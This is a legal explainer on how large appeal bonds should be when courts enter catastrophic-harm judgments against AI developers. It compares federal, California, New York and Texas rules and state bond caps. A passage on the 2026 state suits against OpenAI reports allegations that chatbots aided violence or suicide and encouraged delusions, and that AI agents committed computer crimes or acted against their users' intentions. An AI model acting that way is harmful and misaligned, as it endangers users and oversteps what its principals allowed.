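# How large should appeal bonds be for catastrophic-harm judgments against AI developers?

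## What an appeal bond does and whom it protects

An appeal bond is a third party's promise to pay a court judgment if the losing side's appeal fails. Lawyers also call it a supersedeas bond, from the Latin for "you shall desist," because it stops the winner from collecting during the appeal. American courts have used these bonds since colonial times but have never settled on the right size. Many colonies required twice the damages, and a Virginia act of 1659 required half the debt, according to Mayer Brown's *Supersedeas Bonds* (2001), an article that a large law firm wrote from the defendant's side.

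The party that wins money damages is the judgment creditor, and the party that owes them is the judgment debtor. A stay of enforcement is an order or rule that keeps the creditor from collecting during the appeal. Security is anything that backs payment if the appeal fails. It is usually a bond, but it can also be a cash deposit, a pledge of assets or a letter of credit, which is a bank's own promise to pay.

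### Catastrophic harm and the cases so far

Bonding an ordinary judgment is routine, but it becomes difficult when the judgment runs to billions of dollars, as it might if an AI model contributed to a disaster. Drafters have tended to define such disasters by deaths, injuries and dollar losses. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill from an advocacy group concerned with advanced AI, sets it at 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or property damage above $1 billion over twelve months. Here, catastrophic harm means harm of roughly that scale with an AI model among its causes.

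That test applies to the harm, not to the size of the judgment. In the 1980s, for example, a Texas jury awarded the oil company Pennzoil more than $10.5 billion against its rival Texaco over a failed takeover in which nobody was hurt.

As of December 2026, no court has entered a catastrophic-harm judgment against an AI developer. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) covers eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs against OpenAI, all from one week in October. Many of the states' claims resemble ones they had just settled with Meta. In the same week, Tech Justice Law (2026), a litigation group, announced three suits against OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of a 15-year-old and harms to mental health. The allegations are grave but unproven, and the private ones concern injuries to individuals. The first judge to set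 security for a catastrophic-harm judgment will draw on cases about oil spills, cigarettes and corporate takeovers.

A hypothetical developer has assets of $60 billion and liabilities of $30 billion, not counting the judgment. It holds $12 billion in cash, spends $8 billion a year more than it takes in, and has a private valuation of $300 billion. A court has ordered it to pay $10 billion in compensatory damages and $5 billion in punitive damages. Its appeal will take two years, and the judgment earns 5% simple interest.

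### From judgment to payment

A jury's verdict alone does not entitle the plaintiff to collect. The developer can ask the trial judge to set the verdict aside, order a new trial or cut the award. The verdict becomes a judgment when the judge signs it and the clerk enters it on the court's docket. Rendleman (2006) explains in *A Cap on the Defendant's Appeal Bond?* that this starts two periods, one until the plaintiff may begin collecting and one until the defendant's deadline to file a notice of appeal.

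In federal court, a creditor has to wait 30 days to collect on a judgment. The wait used to be 14 days, so it ended before the debtor's 28-day deadline for filing certain motions against the judgment. A 2018 amendment closed that gap, according to the legal alert *Automatic Stay of Federal Judgments Extended to 30 days*. A judge can end the wait early if the debtor looks likely to dissipate its assets.

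After that, collection can begin. The creditor's main tool is a writ of execution, a court order under which an officer seizes the debtor's property. Federal Civil Rule 69 also lets the creditor demand information about assets from anyone, including the debtor (reprinted in Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026, *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*). State law supplies most of the remaining procedure. It typically includes garnishment, which intercepts money that banks or customers owe the debtor, and liens on real estate.

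Filing an appeal does not stop any of this. A federal debtor ordinarily has 30 days from entry of the judgment to file its notice, or 30 days from the ruling on the last of certain post-judgment motions. Under Appellate Rule 3, which the same editors reprint in *Title II. Appeal From a Judgment or Order of a District Court*, the timely notice is the only step on which the appeal's validity depends. So a debtor can usually appeal without posting a bond for the judgment. It simply has no protection while it does so, and the creditor may go on seizing assets as the briefs go in. (The court may separately require a bond for the costs of the appeal, normally a far smaller sum. Strict usage reserves "appeal bond" for that one, but the debate over large judgments long ago merged the two terms.)

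A debtor that wants protection asks for a stay and offers security to get it. It must ordinarily ask the trial court first, but it can ask the court of appeals if the trial court refuses or if going to the trial court first would be impracticable.

The parties then wait for the appeal to be decided. The median federal appeal took 11.8 months in 2005, according to figures Rendleman cites, and cases with huge punitive awards take longer at every stage. The Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and the courts were still considering the punitive damages in December 2006. During a debate on bond caps, an Alaska state senator observed that many participants in the case had died waiting.

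If the appellate court affirms, the creditor collects the judgment with interest, from the debtor or the security. If the court reduces the award, the creditor collects the smaller sum. If it reverses outright, the creditor gets nothing and the court releases the security.

A debtor that had no stay and has already paid can sue for its money back after winning its appeal, but it may recover less than it lost. In the libel case that became *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the newspaper's co-defendants were ministers who could not afford bonds against a $500,000 verdict. Officers seized their cars and sold them during the appeals. The Supreme Court later threw out the verdict, and the ministers recovered the sale price, which for the Reverend Joseph Lowery's car was $800. Similarly, an AI developer whose creditors had sold its data centers could claim the proceeds but would not get the data centers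 back. If the creditors were thousands of injured people who had spent the money on medical care, the developer might not recover even the proceeds.

### How the surety fits in

The company that issues the bond, called the surety, promises to pay the creditor if the debtor does not. In return, the debtor pays a fee, called a premium, hands over collateral, and must repay the surety for anything it pays out. This duty to repay distinguishes the bond from ordinary insurance. An insurer expects to bear some losses, whereas a surety intends to bear none and prices the bond accordingly.

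Rendleman reported a going premium of 3% of the bond's face amount, though federal judges in the 1980s had guessed at 1%. On a $15 billion bond, before any allowance for interest, the premium would be $450 million at 3% or $150 million at 1%, and twice that if the surety charges annually and the appeal takes two years. The surety keeps the premium even if the debtor wins, but a debtor that gets the judgment reversed can usually recover it from the creditor as a cost of the appeal under Federal Appellate Rule 39. In *City of San Antonio v. Hotels.com* (2021), the Supreme Court upheld a costs award of more than $2 million, most of it for bond premiums, against the side that had won at trial.

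Collateral is the harder part. Sureties ask for cash or for an irrevocable letter of credit that will stay good if the debtor goes bankrupt. The invented developer has $12 billion in cash, so it could not fully collateralize a $15 billion bond with cash. A single surety may also lack the capacity for a bond of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, in which case the debtor has to assemble several, along with banks and reinsurers. Security of this size is possible, since Exxon posted $6.75 billion at one stage of the Valdez litigation and $4.8 billion at another. But Exxon was a profitable oil company, and sureties would find a developer that loses $8 billion a year a much less attractive customer.

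If the appeal fails and the debtor does not pay, the creditor does not have to file a new lawsuit against the surety. A surety that provides a bond in federal court submits to that court's jurisdiction, so the creditor can enforce the bond by motion. The surety then takes the collateral. If the collateral does not cover the full amount, the surety seeks the rest from the debtor or from anyone who agreed to indemnify it.

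### Too little security and too much

If the court granted the invented developer a stay without requiring any security, the developer's cash would run out after 18 months, six months before the end of the appeal. Over the two years, it would spend $16 billion more than it received. Unless investors put in more money, or the spending bought things that hold their value, its net assets would shrink from $30 billion to $14 billion, which is less than the judgment even before interest. Given the developer's $300 billion valuation, investors might well put in more, but they would have no obligation to.

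This can happen even if the developer acts honestly. A debtor that gives its property away to escape a judgment commits a fraudulent conveyance, and a court will probably undo the transfer. But that doctrine is little help against salaries and electricity bills paid at a fair price. It also doesn't generally reach an honest new loan, and a lender who takes the developer's chips or buildings as collateral will rank ahead of an unsecured judgment creditor when the appeal ends. The stay makes the creditor's position worse by preventing it from obtaining the liens that would have secured its priority. The best reason for requiring security is that the court is taking away the creditor's means of protecting itself and ought to replace it.

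Delay can also be profitable. A developer that would pay 9% to borrow elsewhere saves $600 million a year by owing a $15 billion judgment at 5% interest.

Requiring too much security can also do harm, by pressuring a defendant to settle before an appeal is heard. In *O'Keefe v. Loewen*, a Mississippi jury returned a $500 million verdict against Loewen, a chain of funeral homes, in a contract dispute. Mississippi then required a bond of 125% of the judgment, or $625 million. The plaintiff's lawyer listed the property he would take if Loewen did not post the bond within ten days, including the corporate jet and the yacht. The parties settled for about $175 million, so it is unknown whether the verdict would have survived an appeal.

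Appellate courts have eliminated some enormous awards, including the $145 billion in punitive damages that Florida smokers won from tobacco companies and the more than $10 billion that Illinois smokers won from Philip Morris. Rendleman treats the two cases as evidence that defendants need a workable route to appeal. Two cases picked for their size don't show how often large verdicts are overturned, but they do show that an appeal can erase a liability of billions of dollars. If the bond has already ruined the company, a reversal comes too late for its employees, customers and suppliers, as well as its shareholders.

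The invented developer is a difficult case because both dangers come from its shortage of cash relative to what it owes. The creditor therefore badly needs security, but the developer will struggle to provide it.

### Compensatory and punitive damages

Compensatory damages pay for what the plaintiff lost, such as medical bills, earnings or destroyed property. Punitive damages punish the defendant and deter others. The defendant owes the plaintiff both under the judgment, so a rule that requires security for the full judgment covers both.

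Mayer Brown argues that the law should treat compensatory and punitive damages differently, because a plaintiff who cannot collect compensatory damages has suffered a real loss, while one who cannot collect punitive damages has missed a windfall. This argument has some merit, but it understates the importance of deterrence. Punitive awards deter only if companies expect to pay them, and deterrence matters a good deal when the conduct could kill hundreds of people. The Virginia Supreme Court, interpreting its own state's statute, held that security was meant to cover the whole judgment and that a trial judge could not require less from a solvent debtor.

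The more practical difference is that punitive awards are more likely to be reduced after the verdict. The first verdict against the drugmaker Merck over its painkiller Vioxx was $253.4 million, of which $229 million was punitive; a Texas statute limited the punitive part to $1.6 million. The US Constitution also limits punitive awards, and courts consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, and the civil penalties for similar misconduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court suggested that ratios above nine to one would rarely be upheld. In the Valdez case, courts had reduced the jury's $5 billion punitive award to $2.5 billion by the end of 2006, and in 2008 the Supreme Court, applying maritime law, cut it to about $500 million.

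Not every punitive award is vulnerable on appeal. The hypothetical developer owes $5 billion in punitive damages on $10 billion of compensatory damages, a ratio of one to two. It could still challenge the finding that its conduct deserved punishment, but the ratio would give it little basis for arguing that the award is excessive.

### What a bond cannot do

An appeal bond sets aside money that might otherwise be gone when the appeal ends. It can also add a new source of payment, because the surety owes the full bond even if the debtor's collateral is worth less than expected. But sureties ask for good collateral to avoid that shortfall, and a large bond is likely to be backed mostly by the debtor's own wealth, held more safely.

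So a bond can do little for victims when the company could never have paid the full judgment. If the invented developer's model had caused $200 billion of harm and the victims had won judgments for all of it, the developer's $30 billion of net assets could not cover them under any bonding rule. The developer would be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages it owes, and the rest would have to come from insurance or guarantees it had arranged before the harm occurred.

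## Working out the governing rule and the full amount

The size of an appeal bond depends first on which court entered the judgment. A state court applies its own state's rule, while a federal court applies Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 62, even to claims under state law. For those claims, the developer can argue that a state limit on security also applies. The location of the developer's assets matters later, if the creditor tries to collect the judgment in another state.

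The parties usually settle which court will hear the case years before anyone thinks about a bond. Victims of an AI disaster would probably sue under state law, for negligence or a defective product, and could often choose between the state where they were hurt and the developer's home state. If the victims and the developer are citizens of different states, the developer can usually move the case to federal court, unless the victims sued in its home state.

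The full amount is the security that the court's rule requires before any cap or reduction. Interest on the invented developer's $15 billion judgment is $750 million a year, or $1.5 billion by the end of the appeal. The full amount for that judgment could be from $11 billion to $30 billion, depending on the court.

### Federal court

*Rule 62. Stay of Proceedings to Enforce a Judgment*, in the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, sets the 30-day wait before a creditor can collect on a federal court judgment. The judge can lengthen the wait or replace it with a stay that requires security. According to the committee notes, a judge who ends the wait early can require the creditor to post security, which would help a developer that lost property to its creditors and then won its appeal.

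After the 30 days, the debtor needs a stay under Rule 62(b), which it can get at any time after judgment by providing "a bond or other security." The stay begins when the court approves the security, so a debtor that files its bond on the last day may still be exposed to enforcement. BAFFC (2017), the bar association for the Fifth Federal Circuit, called the old 14-day wait a short window for getting a bond approved. Thirty days is still a short time to assemble sureties for a bond of more than $15 billion. A developer that needs such a bond should ask for a longer temporary stay as soon as the clerk enters the judgment.

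Rule 62 does not set a bond amount. Rule 73(d) of the original federal rules required a bond large enough to cover the whole judgment, costs on the appeal, interest and damages for delay, unless the judge found good cause for a different sum. New appellate rules replaced that provision in 1968 without keeping its formula, but *The Applicability of State Appeal Bond Caps* (Wenger 2014) found that most federal courts continued to use it. For the invented developer, the formula gives $16.5 billion, plus costs that would be trivial by comparison.

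Some federal judges use a multiple of the judgment instead. In one order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho cited 1.25 to 1.5 times the judgment as typical. The debtor in that case, Battelle, first offered 115% of the judgment, then raised the offer to 125%, or about $1.06 million, at the creditor's request. At 1.25 to 1.5 times the judgment, the invented developer's bond would be between $18.75 billion and $22.5 billion.

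A multiple is convenient in a small case because nobody has to estimate the interest. Battelle's 25% margin was only about $213,000. On a $15 billion judgment, a 25% margin is $3.75 billion, two and a half times the interest that would accrue over two years. For a judgment this large, the judge should estimate the length of the appeal and calculate the interest.

The estimate should cover the whole period of the stay. If the developer's appeal takes three years instead of two, a bond fixed at $16.5 billion will fall $750 million short. The committee notes to Rule 62 suggest that a debtor may find it convenient to arrange one bond that lasts from the post-judgment motions until the appellate court issues its mandate, the order that ends the appeal. A separate statute governs stays while the Supreme Court decides whether to take the case.

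### California, New York and Texas

In California, an appeal automatically stays many judgments, but money judgments are the most significant exception, according to Los Angeles Lawyer (2020). Under the California Code of Civil Procedure's *Section 917.1* (2026), an appeal does not stop the creditor from collecting on a judgment for "money or the payment of money" unless the debtor gives an undertaking, California's name for the bond. Jurisco's *Supersedeas Bond in California*, a guide from a bond company, puts the amount at one and a half times the judgment if the bond is issued by an admitted surety insurer (one authorized to do business in the state), or twice the judgment if individuals back it with their own wealth.

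For the invented developer, that means $22.5 billion with an admitted surety. The $7.5 billion margin would cover ten years of interest at 5%. With individual sureties the figure would be $30 billion, which equals the developer's net assets before the judgment and which individuals probably could not back. The California Legislature's *SB 1478* (2012) would have capped these undertakings at $25 million, but it did not become law, and the legislature last amended the section in 1993.

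New York requires less. *Section 5519. Stay of enforcement* (New York State Senate, 2020), part of the state's Civil Practice Law and Rules (CPLR), grants a stay without a court order once the debtor serves a notice of appeal and gives an undertaking "in that sum," meaning the sum the judgment orders it to pay. One New York trial court, in a decision on FindLaw, held that the provision sets no deadline for giving the undertaking and noted that obtaining a bond can be complex. But the provision does not protect the debtor until it gives the undertaking.

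It is less clear whether the New York sum includes future interest. Jurisco's *Appeal Bonds in New York* says that the bond must cover the judgment, costs and interest at the state's 9% rate, but the statute's words "in that sum" don't obviously require this. Elsewhere in section 5519, the legislature required an insurer's undertaking to cover the insured part of the judgment "plus interest and costs," so its omission of interest here may be deliberate. The invented developer could therefore argue for $15 billion, while its creditor would ask for $16.5 billion, or $17.7 billion at the real New York rate. A developer that wants a secure stay should include the interest, because a dispute over the bond could leave its property exposed while the court decides.

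The insurer provision could also reduce the amount the developer must secure itself. If an insurer is defending the case and its policy limit is less than the judgment, the insurer can stay enforcement up to that limit with a sworn statement and its own promise to pay. With a $1 billion policy, the developer would need an undertaking for the other $14 billion.

Texas leaves punitive damages out of the calculation. The Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code's *Section 52.006. Amount of Security for Money Judgment* sets the amount as the sum of compensatory damages, interest for the estimated length of the appeal, and costs awarded in the judgment. The Texas Rules of Appellate Procedure's *Rule 24.2. Amount of Bond, Deposit, or Security* (2026) uses the same formula. Both cap the amount at half the debtor's net worth or $25 million, whichever is lower.

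The Texas formula does not specify which part of the judgment the interest runs on. If it runs only on the compensatory damages, the invented developer's full amount is $11 billion. If it runs on the punitive damages as well, it is $11.5 billion. In a case involving Frankel Offshore Energy, described in an opinion on Cetient, the trial judge left the main award out of the base but still counted eighteen months of interest on it, which came to $300,628.12. The appeals court did not have to decide whether that was right, and Jamison, in *Concurring Opinion*, urged the legislature to clarify the statute. The lower figure seems more natural, since it would be odd to secure the interest on a debt but not the debt itself. Either way, the bond should include some interest. Wright (2013), in *Supersedeas on the Ground*, cites a Texas decision calling a bond without it "patently ineffective" and reports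 that courts often require one to two years' worth.

The table compares these amounts, leaving out costs. The coverage ratio is the security divided by the $15 billion judgment.

| Court and method | Calculation | Full amount | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal, judgment plus interest | $15bn + $1.5bn | $16.5bn | 1.10 |
| Federal, 1.25 times the judgment | $15bn × 1.25 | $18.75bn | 1.25 |
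| California, admitted surety | $15bn × 1.5 | $22.5bn | 1.50 |
| California, individual sureties | $15bn × 2 | $30bn | 2.00 |
| New York, judgment only | $15bn | $15bn | 1.00 |
| New York, with interest at 5% | $15bn + $1.5bn | $16.5bn | 1.10 |
| Texas, interest on compensatory damages | $10bn + $1bn | $11bn | 0.73 |
| Texas, interest on all damages | $10bn + $1.5bn | $11.5bn | 0.77 |

The developer's cash would cover the full amount only under the Texas formula, and posting that amount would leave the company almost no money to operate.

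### Whether a state cap applies in federal court

A Texas state court could not require a bond of more than $25 million from the hypothetical developer. A federal court in the same city, using the usual formula, would start at $16.5 billion, 660 times as much. The developer would therefore have good reason to argue that the Texas cap also applies in federal court, and it could do so in two ways.

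Under Rule 62(f), if state law makes a judgment a lien on the debtor's property, a judgment debtor in federal court can get the same stay the state's courts would give. This makes some sense because a creditor with a lien already has some protection and needs less from a bond. The rule applies whether the plaintiffs sued under state or federal law.

The leading decision on the Texas cap is the Fifth Circuit's *MM Steel, L.P. v. JSW Steel (USA) Incorporated* (2014). A steel distributor had won an antitrust judgment of more than $150 million against several companies, and one of them, JSW, asked to post $25 million. The judges refused by two votes to one. They asked whether a creditor could turn a Texas judgment into a lien through "ministerial acts," meaning routine paperwork, and decided that it could not. The creditor has to prepare and record an abstract, a summary of the judgment containing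 seven items that the judgment might not include. Texas courts have rejected defective abstracts, including one that listed the debtor under her maiden name. A debtor can also defeat the lien by posting security and getting a favorable court ruling.

Judge Edith Jones dissented. She pointed out that the abstract is a one-page form that any competent lawyer could complete. She also relied on *Castillo v. Montelepre* (1993), in which the same court had applied Louisiana's more generous stay law for the benefit of a state compensation fund, even though the fund's property could not be subject to a lien. In her view, the creditor needed only enough protection under state law, and $25 million plus the chance to record a lien was enough.

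Jones has a good point about the paperwork, and it is strange for $16.5 billion to depend on it. But her test works poorly for a very large judgment. In *MM Steel* the capped bond would have covered about a sixth of the debt, while for the invented developer it would cover only 1/600. The creditor would have to rely on the lien for nearly all the rest. A Texas judgment lien attaches to real estate, so it would not reach the developer's cash, and earlier mortgages on the developer's data centers would probably take priority over it.

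Courts have reached different results under other states' lien laws. The Fifth Circuit accepted that Louisiana judgments qualify as liens, because the creditor only has to file the judgment itself, and a federal court in Georgia held that a Georgia judgment is a lien on the debtor's property. In its brief, MM Steel (2014) cited contrary decisions from Connecticut and the Northern District of California, which includes San Francisco. The California ruling matters less for this dispute, since the state's general rule has no bond cap for a developer to invoke.

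The second route is the *Erie* doctrine, named after a 1938 Supreme Court case. Under it, a federal court hearing a state-law claim applies the state's substantive law but follows federal procedure. *MM Steel* did not settle how this affects bond caps because the plaintiff had a federal antitrust claim, but a court would face the question directly in a negligence suit over an AI disaster.

Older decisions disagree, and most concern local governments that state law exempted from posting a bond. A Missouri federal court honored such an exemption in 1953, with little explanation. In *Wilmer v. Board of County Commissioners*, Van Bebber (1993) held that a Kansas county had to post security for a $638,457.30 judgment despite a state exemption. He adopted an Ohio federal court's reasoning that a bond has nothing to do with who should win the case, since a debtor can appeal without one.

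That reasoning is less convincing when the bond is enormous. A debtor that cannot afford the bond may settle before anyone hears its appeal, as Loewen did in Mississippi. Wenger considers this argument. He thinks Rule 62 does not fully settle how much security a debtor must post, so courts should go on to the *Erie* analysis. Under the usual version of that analysis, a cap probably would not change the outcome of a case enough to require a federal court to apply it. But if a court accepted that caps change settlements enough to meet that test, Wenger would have it weigh the state and federal interests, and he thinks the state's interest would outweigh the federal one.

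More recent Supreme Court law helps the creditor. SCOTUSblog's *Berk v. Choy* (2026) reports a 9–0 decision that Delaware could not require malpractice plaintiffs in federal court to file a medical expert's affidavit. It explains that if a valid federal rule answers the disputed question, the federal court follows that rule without reaching the *Erie* analysis, even if the state law is substantive. In *Burlington Northern Railroad v. Woods* (1987), which FindLaw reproduces, the Court had already refused to apply Alabama's automatic penalty for unsuccessful appeals because a federal rule left penalties to the judge's discretion. A creditor would argue that a state bond cap should not apply either, because it removes the federal judge's discretion to reject security as too small.

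The developer has a decent reply, because *Berk* gives priority to the federal rules themselves, and the full-amount formula has not been in any of them since 1968. Judges still follow the formula as a practice. The developer could accept everything in Rule 62(b), including the need for court approval, and still argue that state law should determine the bond amount, which the rule does not specify.

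The creditor has the better case, mainly because Rule 62(f) makes a federal debtor's access to state stay law depend on a lien. If every debtor facing a state-law claim could use the state's cap, that condition would have very little effect in the cases where it matters most. The Ninth Circuit has called the federal bond rule "purely procedural" in an opinion available on FindLaw, although that case was about attorney's fees, not the size of a bond. The Supreme Court has not decided the question, and a developer with billions at stake would raise it.

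A federal judge should first check the state's lien law to see whether Rule 62(f) applies. If it does not, the judge should calculate the full amount under federal practice and explain why the state's bond cap does not control. The judge can still consider the developer's finances when deciding whether to require less.

### Collecting in another state

A judgment does not by itself let the creditor seize property in every state. If the hypothetical developer loses in Texas but keeps its bank accounts in New York, the creditor has to file the Texas judgment in New York and follow New York's collection procedures.

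*Section 5404. Stay* of the New York Civil Practice Law and Rules requires the New York court to stay enforcement until the appeal ends if the developer shows that it is appealing in Texas and has posted the security Texas requires. A developer that has posted $25 million, the Texas cap, can therefore protect its New York accounts too, even though New York would have required at least $15 billion for a judgment of its own.

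If the developer has posted no security in Texas, it can use a second part of section 5404. This part requires the court to stay enforcement on any ground that would stop enforcement of a New York judgment, as long as the developer provides the security that New York requires. The creditor would then have at least $15 billion in security for the judgment.

The case is harder when the original court requires more security than the state where the assets are. Suppose a California court has entered the judgment and the developer cannot post $22.5 billion. It might offer $15 billion in New York under the second part of section 5404, arguing that a New York debtor could get a stay on those terms. The creditor would answer that the first part already covers appeals in other states and requires the security set by the original state, while the second is headed "Based upon other grounds." The heading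 supports the creditor's reading, but the operative words are broad enough for the developer to make the argument. The argument would matter more in a state with similar wording and a $25 million cap. Even if the developer won, the stay would only protect its property in that state, and the creditor could go on collecting in California.

Many states, including New York, base their laws on judgments from other states on the same uniform act, but California has its own statute. Since many AI developers have offices and bank accounts in California, their lawyers should check that statute as soon as the developer loses a case elsewhere.

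Under 28 U.S.C. § 1963, a creditor can register a federal judgment in another federal district once the appeal is over, or earlier if the original court finds good cause. A creditor can often show good cause if the developer has few assets in the original court's district and many elsewhere. A stay under Rule 62 would normally stop the creditor from collecting in any district.

### The 2026 attorney general suits

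The states' 2026 suits against OpenAI show how much can depend on the court. Florida sued in June, and on October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own state's courts. The eight October complaints share the same lawyers and long identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix, but if OpenAI lost all eight, it would need to look up eight different bonding rules.

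The states mainly allege that OpenAI told people, particularly parents, that its products were safe without a basis for saying so. They give examples of chatbots helping with violence or suicide, giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging delusions. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Some allegations concern AI agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions. For these, the states cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Iowa has a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents.

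These complaints center on deception and harm to individual users rather than a single disaster, and they are not catastrophic-harm judgments. They are useful here because a state suing after a disaster might well use the same courts and the same kinds of law.

OpenAI would have trouble moving them to federal court. A state is not a citizen of any state, so the company couldn't use the usual route for cases between citizens of different states and would need a federal issue in the claims. Private plaintiffs have more choice. In the same week, four individual suits were filed in San Francisco Superior Court, while a class action over children's data was filed in the federal court for the Northern District of California. If each court entered the hypothetical $15 billion judgment, the state court would require a $22.5 billion bond with an admitted surety, while the federal court could accept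 $16.5 billion.

States that sue under consumer-protection laws often ask for civil penalties, which are fines payable to the government. Rule 62 covers these penalties because it does not distinguish between kinds of money judgment. California's phrase "money or the payment of money" and New York's phrase "directs the payment of a sum of money" are also broad enough to cover them. In all three systems, a $5 billion penalty would need security just as $5 billion in damages would.

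Texas would probably treat a penalty differently. A penalty does not compensate anyone, so on a plain reading of section 52.006 it would not count toward the base. A developer that owed Texas only a $5 billion penalty might have to secure just the court costs, or those costs plus $500 million in interest if a judge followed the approach in the Frankel case. Either way, the bond could not exceed the $25 million cap. The state would then have very little protection if the developer ran out of money during the appeal. Texas legislators who expect their attorney general to bring large cases against AI developers may want to change the formula.

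Under these rules, a developer is not exempt from posting security just because the creditor is a state. The special treatment for governments applies when they are the losing party. New York's state and local governments get an automatic stay when they appeal, and Rotter (2021) explains that California does not require a bond to stay a judgment against the state. Rule 62(e) gives a similar exemption to the federal government but not to the states.

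A bond for the penalty would not suspend an injunction. If a state also won an order that OpenAI change a product or stop offering it, Rule 62(c) would leave that order in force during a federal appeal unless the court decided otherwise. A developer might therefore have to take its model offline during the appeal even if it could raise billions for the money judgment.

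## Applying fixed-dollar and net-worth caps

In more than half the states, calculating the full amount is only the first step, because a statute or court rule also caps the security. The most complete version of the cap is a short formula:

**security = the lowest of (full amount, share of net worth, fixed sum)**

Texas sets the security at the lowest of the full amount needed to secure the judgment, half the debtor's net worth, and $25 million. A company worth $200 million that needs $10 million to secure a judgment posts the full $10 million. A company worth $30 million that needs $100 million posts $15 million, half its net worth. Once the full amount is above $25 million and the debtor is worth more than $50 million, the security stays at $25 million, however large the judgment or the debtor.

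Many states use only part of the formula. Arkansas and Kansas have a $25 million limit with no net-worth term. Idaho caps only the security for punitive damages, so a court there has to add the full amount for compensatory damages to the capped amount for punitive damages.

Two other caps protect only certain defendants and would not help an AI developer. California's $150 million cap applies to tobacco companies that joined a 1998 settlement with the states. New York's applies to doctors, dentists and podiatrists who lose malpractice cases. According to Rendleman, it is $1 million or the limit of the defendant's insurance policy.

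### How two tobacco cases spread the caps

Texas loosened its bonding rule after Texaco could not post a bond for the Pennzoil judgment in the 1980s, but caps did not become a national cause until cigarette companies needed them.

In 2000, the jury in *Engle*, a class action by Florida smokers against tobacco companies, awarded $145 billion in punitive damages. Without a change in the law, the companies would have needed a $164 billion bond to stop the smokers from collecting during the appeal. The Florida legislature limited a defendant's bond for punitive damages in a class action to $100 million.

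That protected the companies' property in Florida, but the smokers could still have taken the judgment to the states where the companies had factories and headquarters, so the companies lobbied there too. Virginia, North Carolina and Georgia each capped the security for punitive damages at $25 million, and Kentucky capped it at $100 million. North Carolina's governor called a special session to pass that state's cap. Legislators approved the bill 48–2 in the Senate and 115–1 in the House, and also passed a resolution urging the companies to buy more of the state's tobacco in gratitude.

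The companies still worried that the Florida courts would find the new cap unconstitutional. Three of them agreed to pay the smokers more than $700 million, which the smokers would keep whatever happened on appeal. An appellate court reversed the $145 billion award in 2003. In 2006 the Florida Supreme Court agreed that the award was excessive and that the case could not continue as a class action. But it let individual smokers sue and rely on the jury's findings about the companies' conduct.

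The second case, *Price v. Philip Morris*, arose in Illinois, which had no cap. In March 2003 a trial judge ordered Philip Morris to pay a class of smokers $10.1 billion, including $3 billion in punitive damages, for deceiving them into thinking that "light" cigarettes were safer. The company said the required $12 billion bond would bankrupt it. It also warned that it might miss a payment of about $2.5 billion due to the states the next month under the 1998 settlement of their lawsuits against the industry. Thirty-seven state attorneys general then asked for a lower bond.

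The trial judge cut the bond to $6.8 billion. An intermediate court rejected the reduction, but the Illinois Supreme Court restored it. In 2005, the Illinois Supreme Court reversed the judgment because federal regulators had approved the terms "light" and "low tar." A lower court revived the judgment in 2014, and the Illinois Supreme Court threw out that ruling in 2015.

*Engle* is good evidence that a rigid full-amount rule can require a larger bond than any company could post. *Price* is weaker evidence for a cap. The judge used his discretion to set a bond worth 67% of the judgment, and Philip Morris posted it, appealed and won. A $25 million cap would have secured 0.25% of the judgment for the smokers. But Philip Morris had to litigate in two higher courts to keep the reduction, and a company with less money might have settled first.

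After *Price*, caps spread quickly. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a business-oriented group of state legislators and executives, supplied a model bill. Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, reported that five states had caps in 2001 and another five required no bond. By April 2004 the two groups together included 34 states, with more than three-quarters of the US population. The caps also became broader. Virginia's and Georgia's first caps covered only punitive damages, but in 2004 both states extended them to compensatory damages.

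### The current rules

The table applies state caps to the $15 billion judgment against the invented developer, assuming a single debtor. It covers five large or influential states and the eight states that Bernard and Hendrix list as suing OpenAI in October 2026.

| State | Cap | What it covers | Security for the invented developer | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Lower of 50% of net worth and $25m | All money judgments | $25m | 0.17% |
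| Florida, ordinary cases | $50m, plus inflation | All civil judgments except in class actions | $50m, plus inflation | 0.33% or slightly more |
| Florida, class actions | Lowest of the award plus interest, 10% of net worth, and $100m | Punitive damages only | At least $10.1bn | At least 67% |
| Mississippi | Lower of 50% of net worth and $35m | All damages | $35m | 0.23% |
| California | $150m | Tobacco companies in the 1998 settlement | $22.5bn with an admitted surety | 150% |
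| New York | $1m or the policy limit | Medical, dental and podiatric malpractice | $15bn to $16.5bn | 100% to 110% |
| Arizona | Lowest of non-punitive damages, 50% of net worth, and $25m | All civil judgments | $25m | 0.17% |
| Arkansas | $25m | All civil money judgments | $25m | 0.17% |
| Idaho | $1m | Punitive damages only | At least $10.001bn | At least 67% |
| Iowa | $100m | Money judgments | $100m | 0.67% |
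| Kansas | $25m | Civil judgments | $25m | 0.17% |
| Montana | None listed | – | The state's full amount | – |
| Nebraska | $50m | Money judgments | $50m | 0.33% |
| West Virginia | $100m | Tobacco companies in the 1998 settlement, except punitive damages | The state's full amount | – |

Lawyers should check these entries against the current statutes. The figures for Mississippi, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas and West Virginia come from *Appeal Bond Reform*, a list of short summaries by the American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns for caps. The figures for Iowa, Montana and Nebraska come from Rendleman's survey, which is twenty years old. Arizona's cap, in section 12-2108 of its Revised Statutes, is newer than that survey.

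A typical cap also has an exception for debtors who are hiding or stripping their assets.

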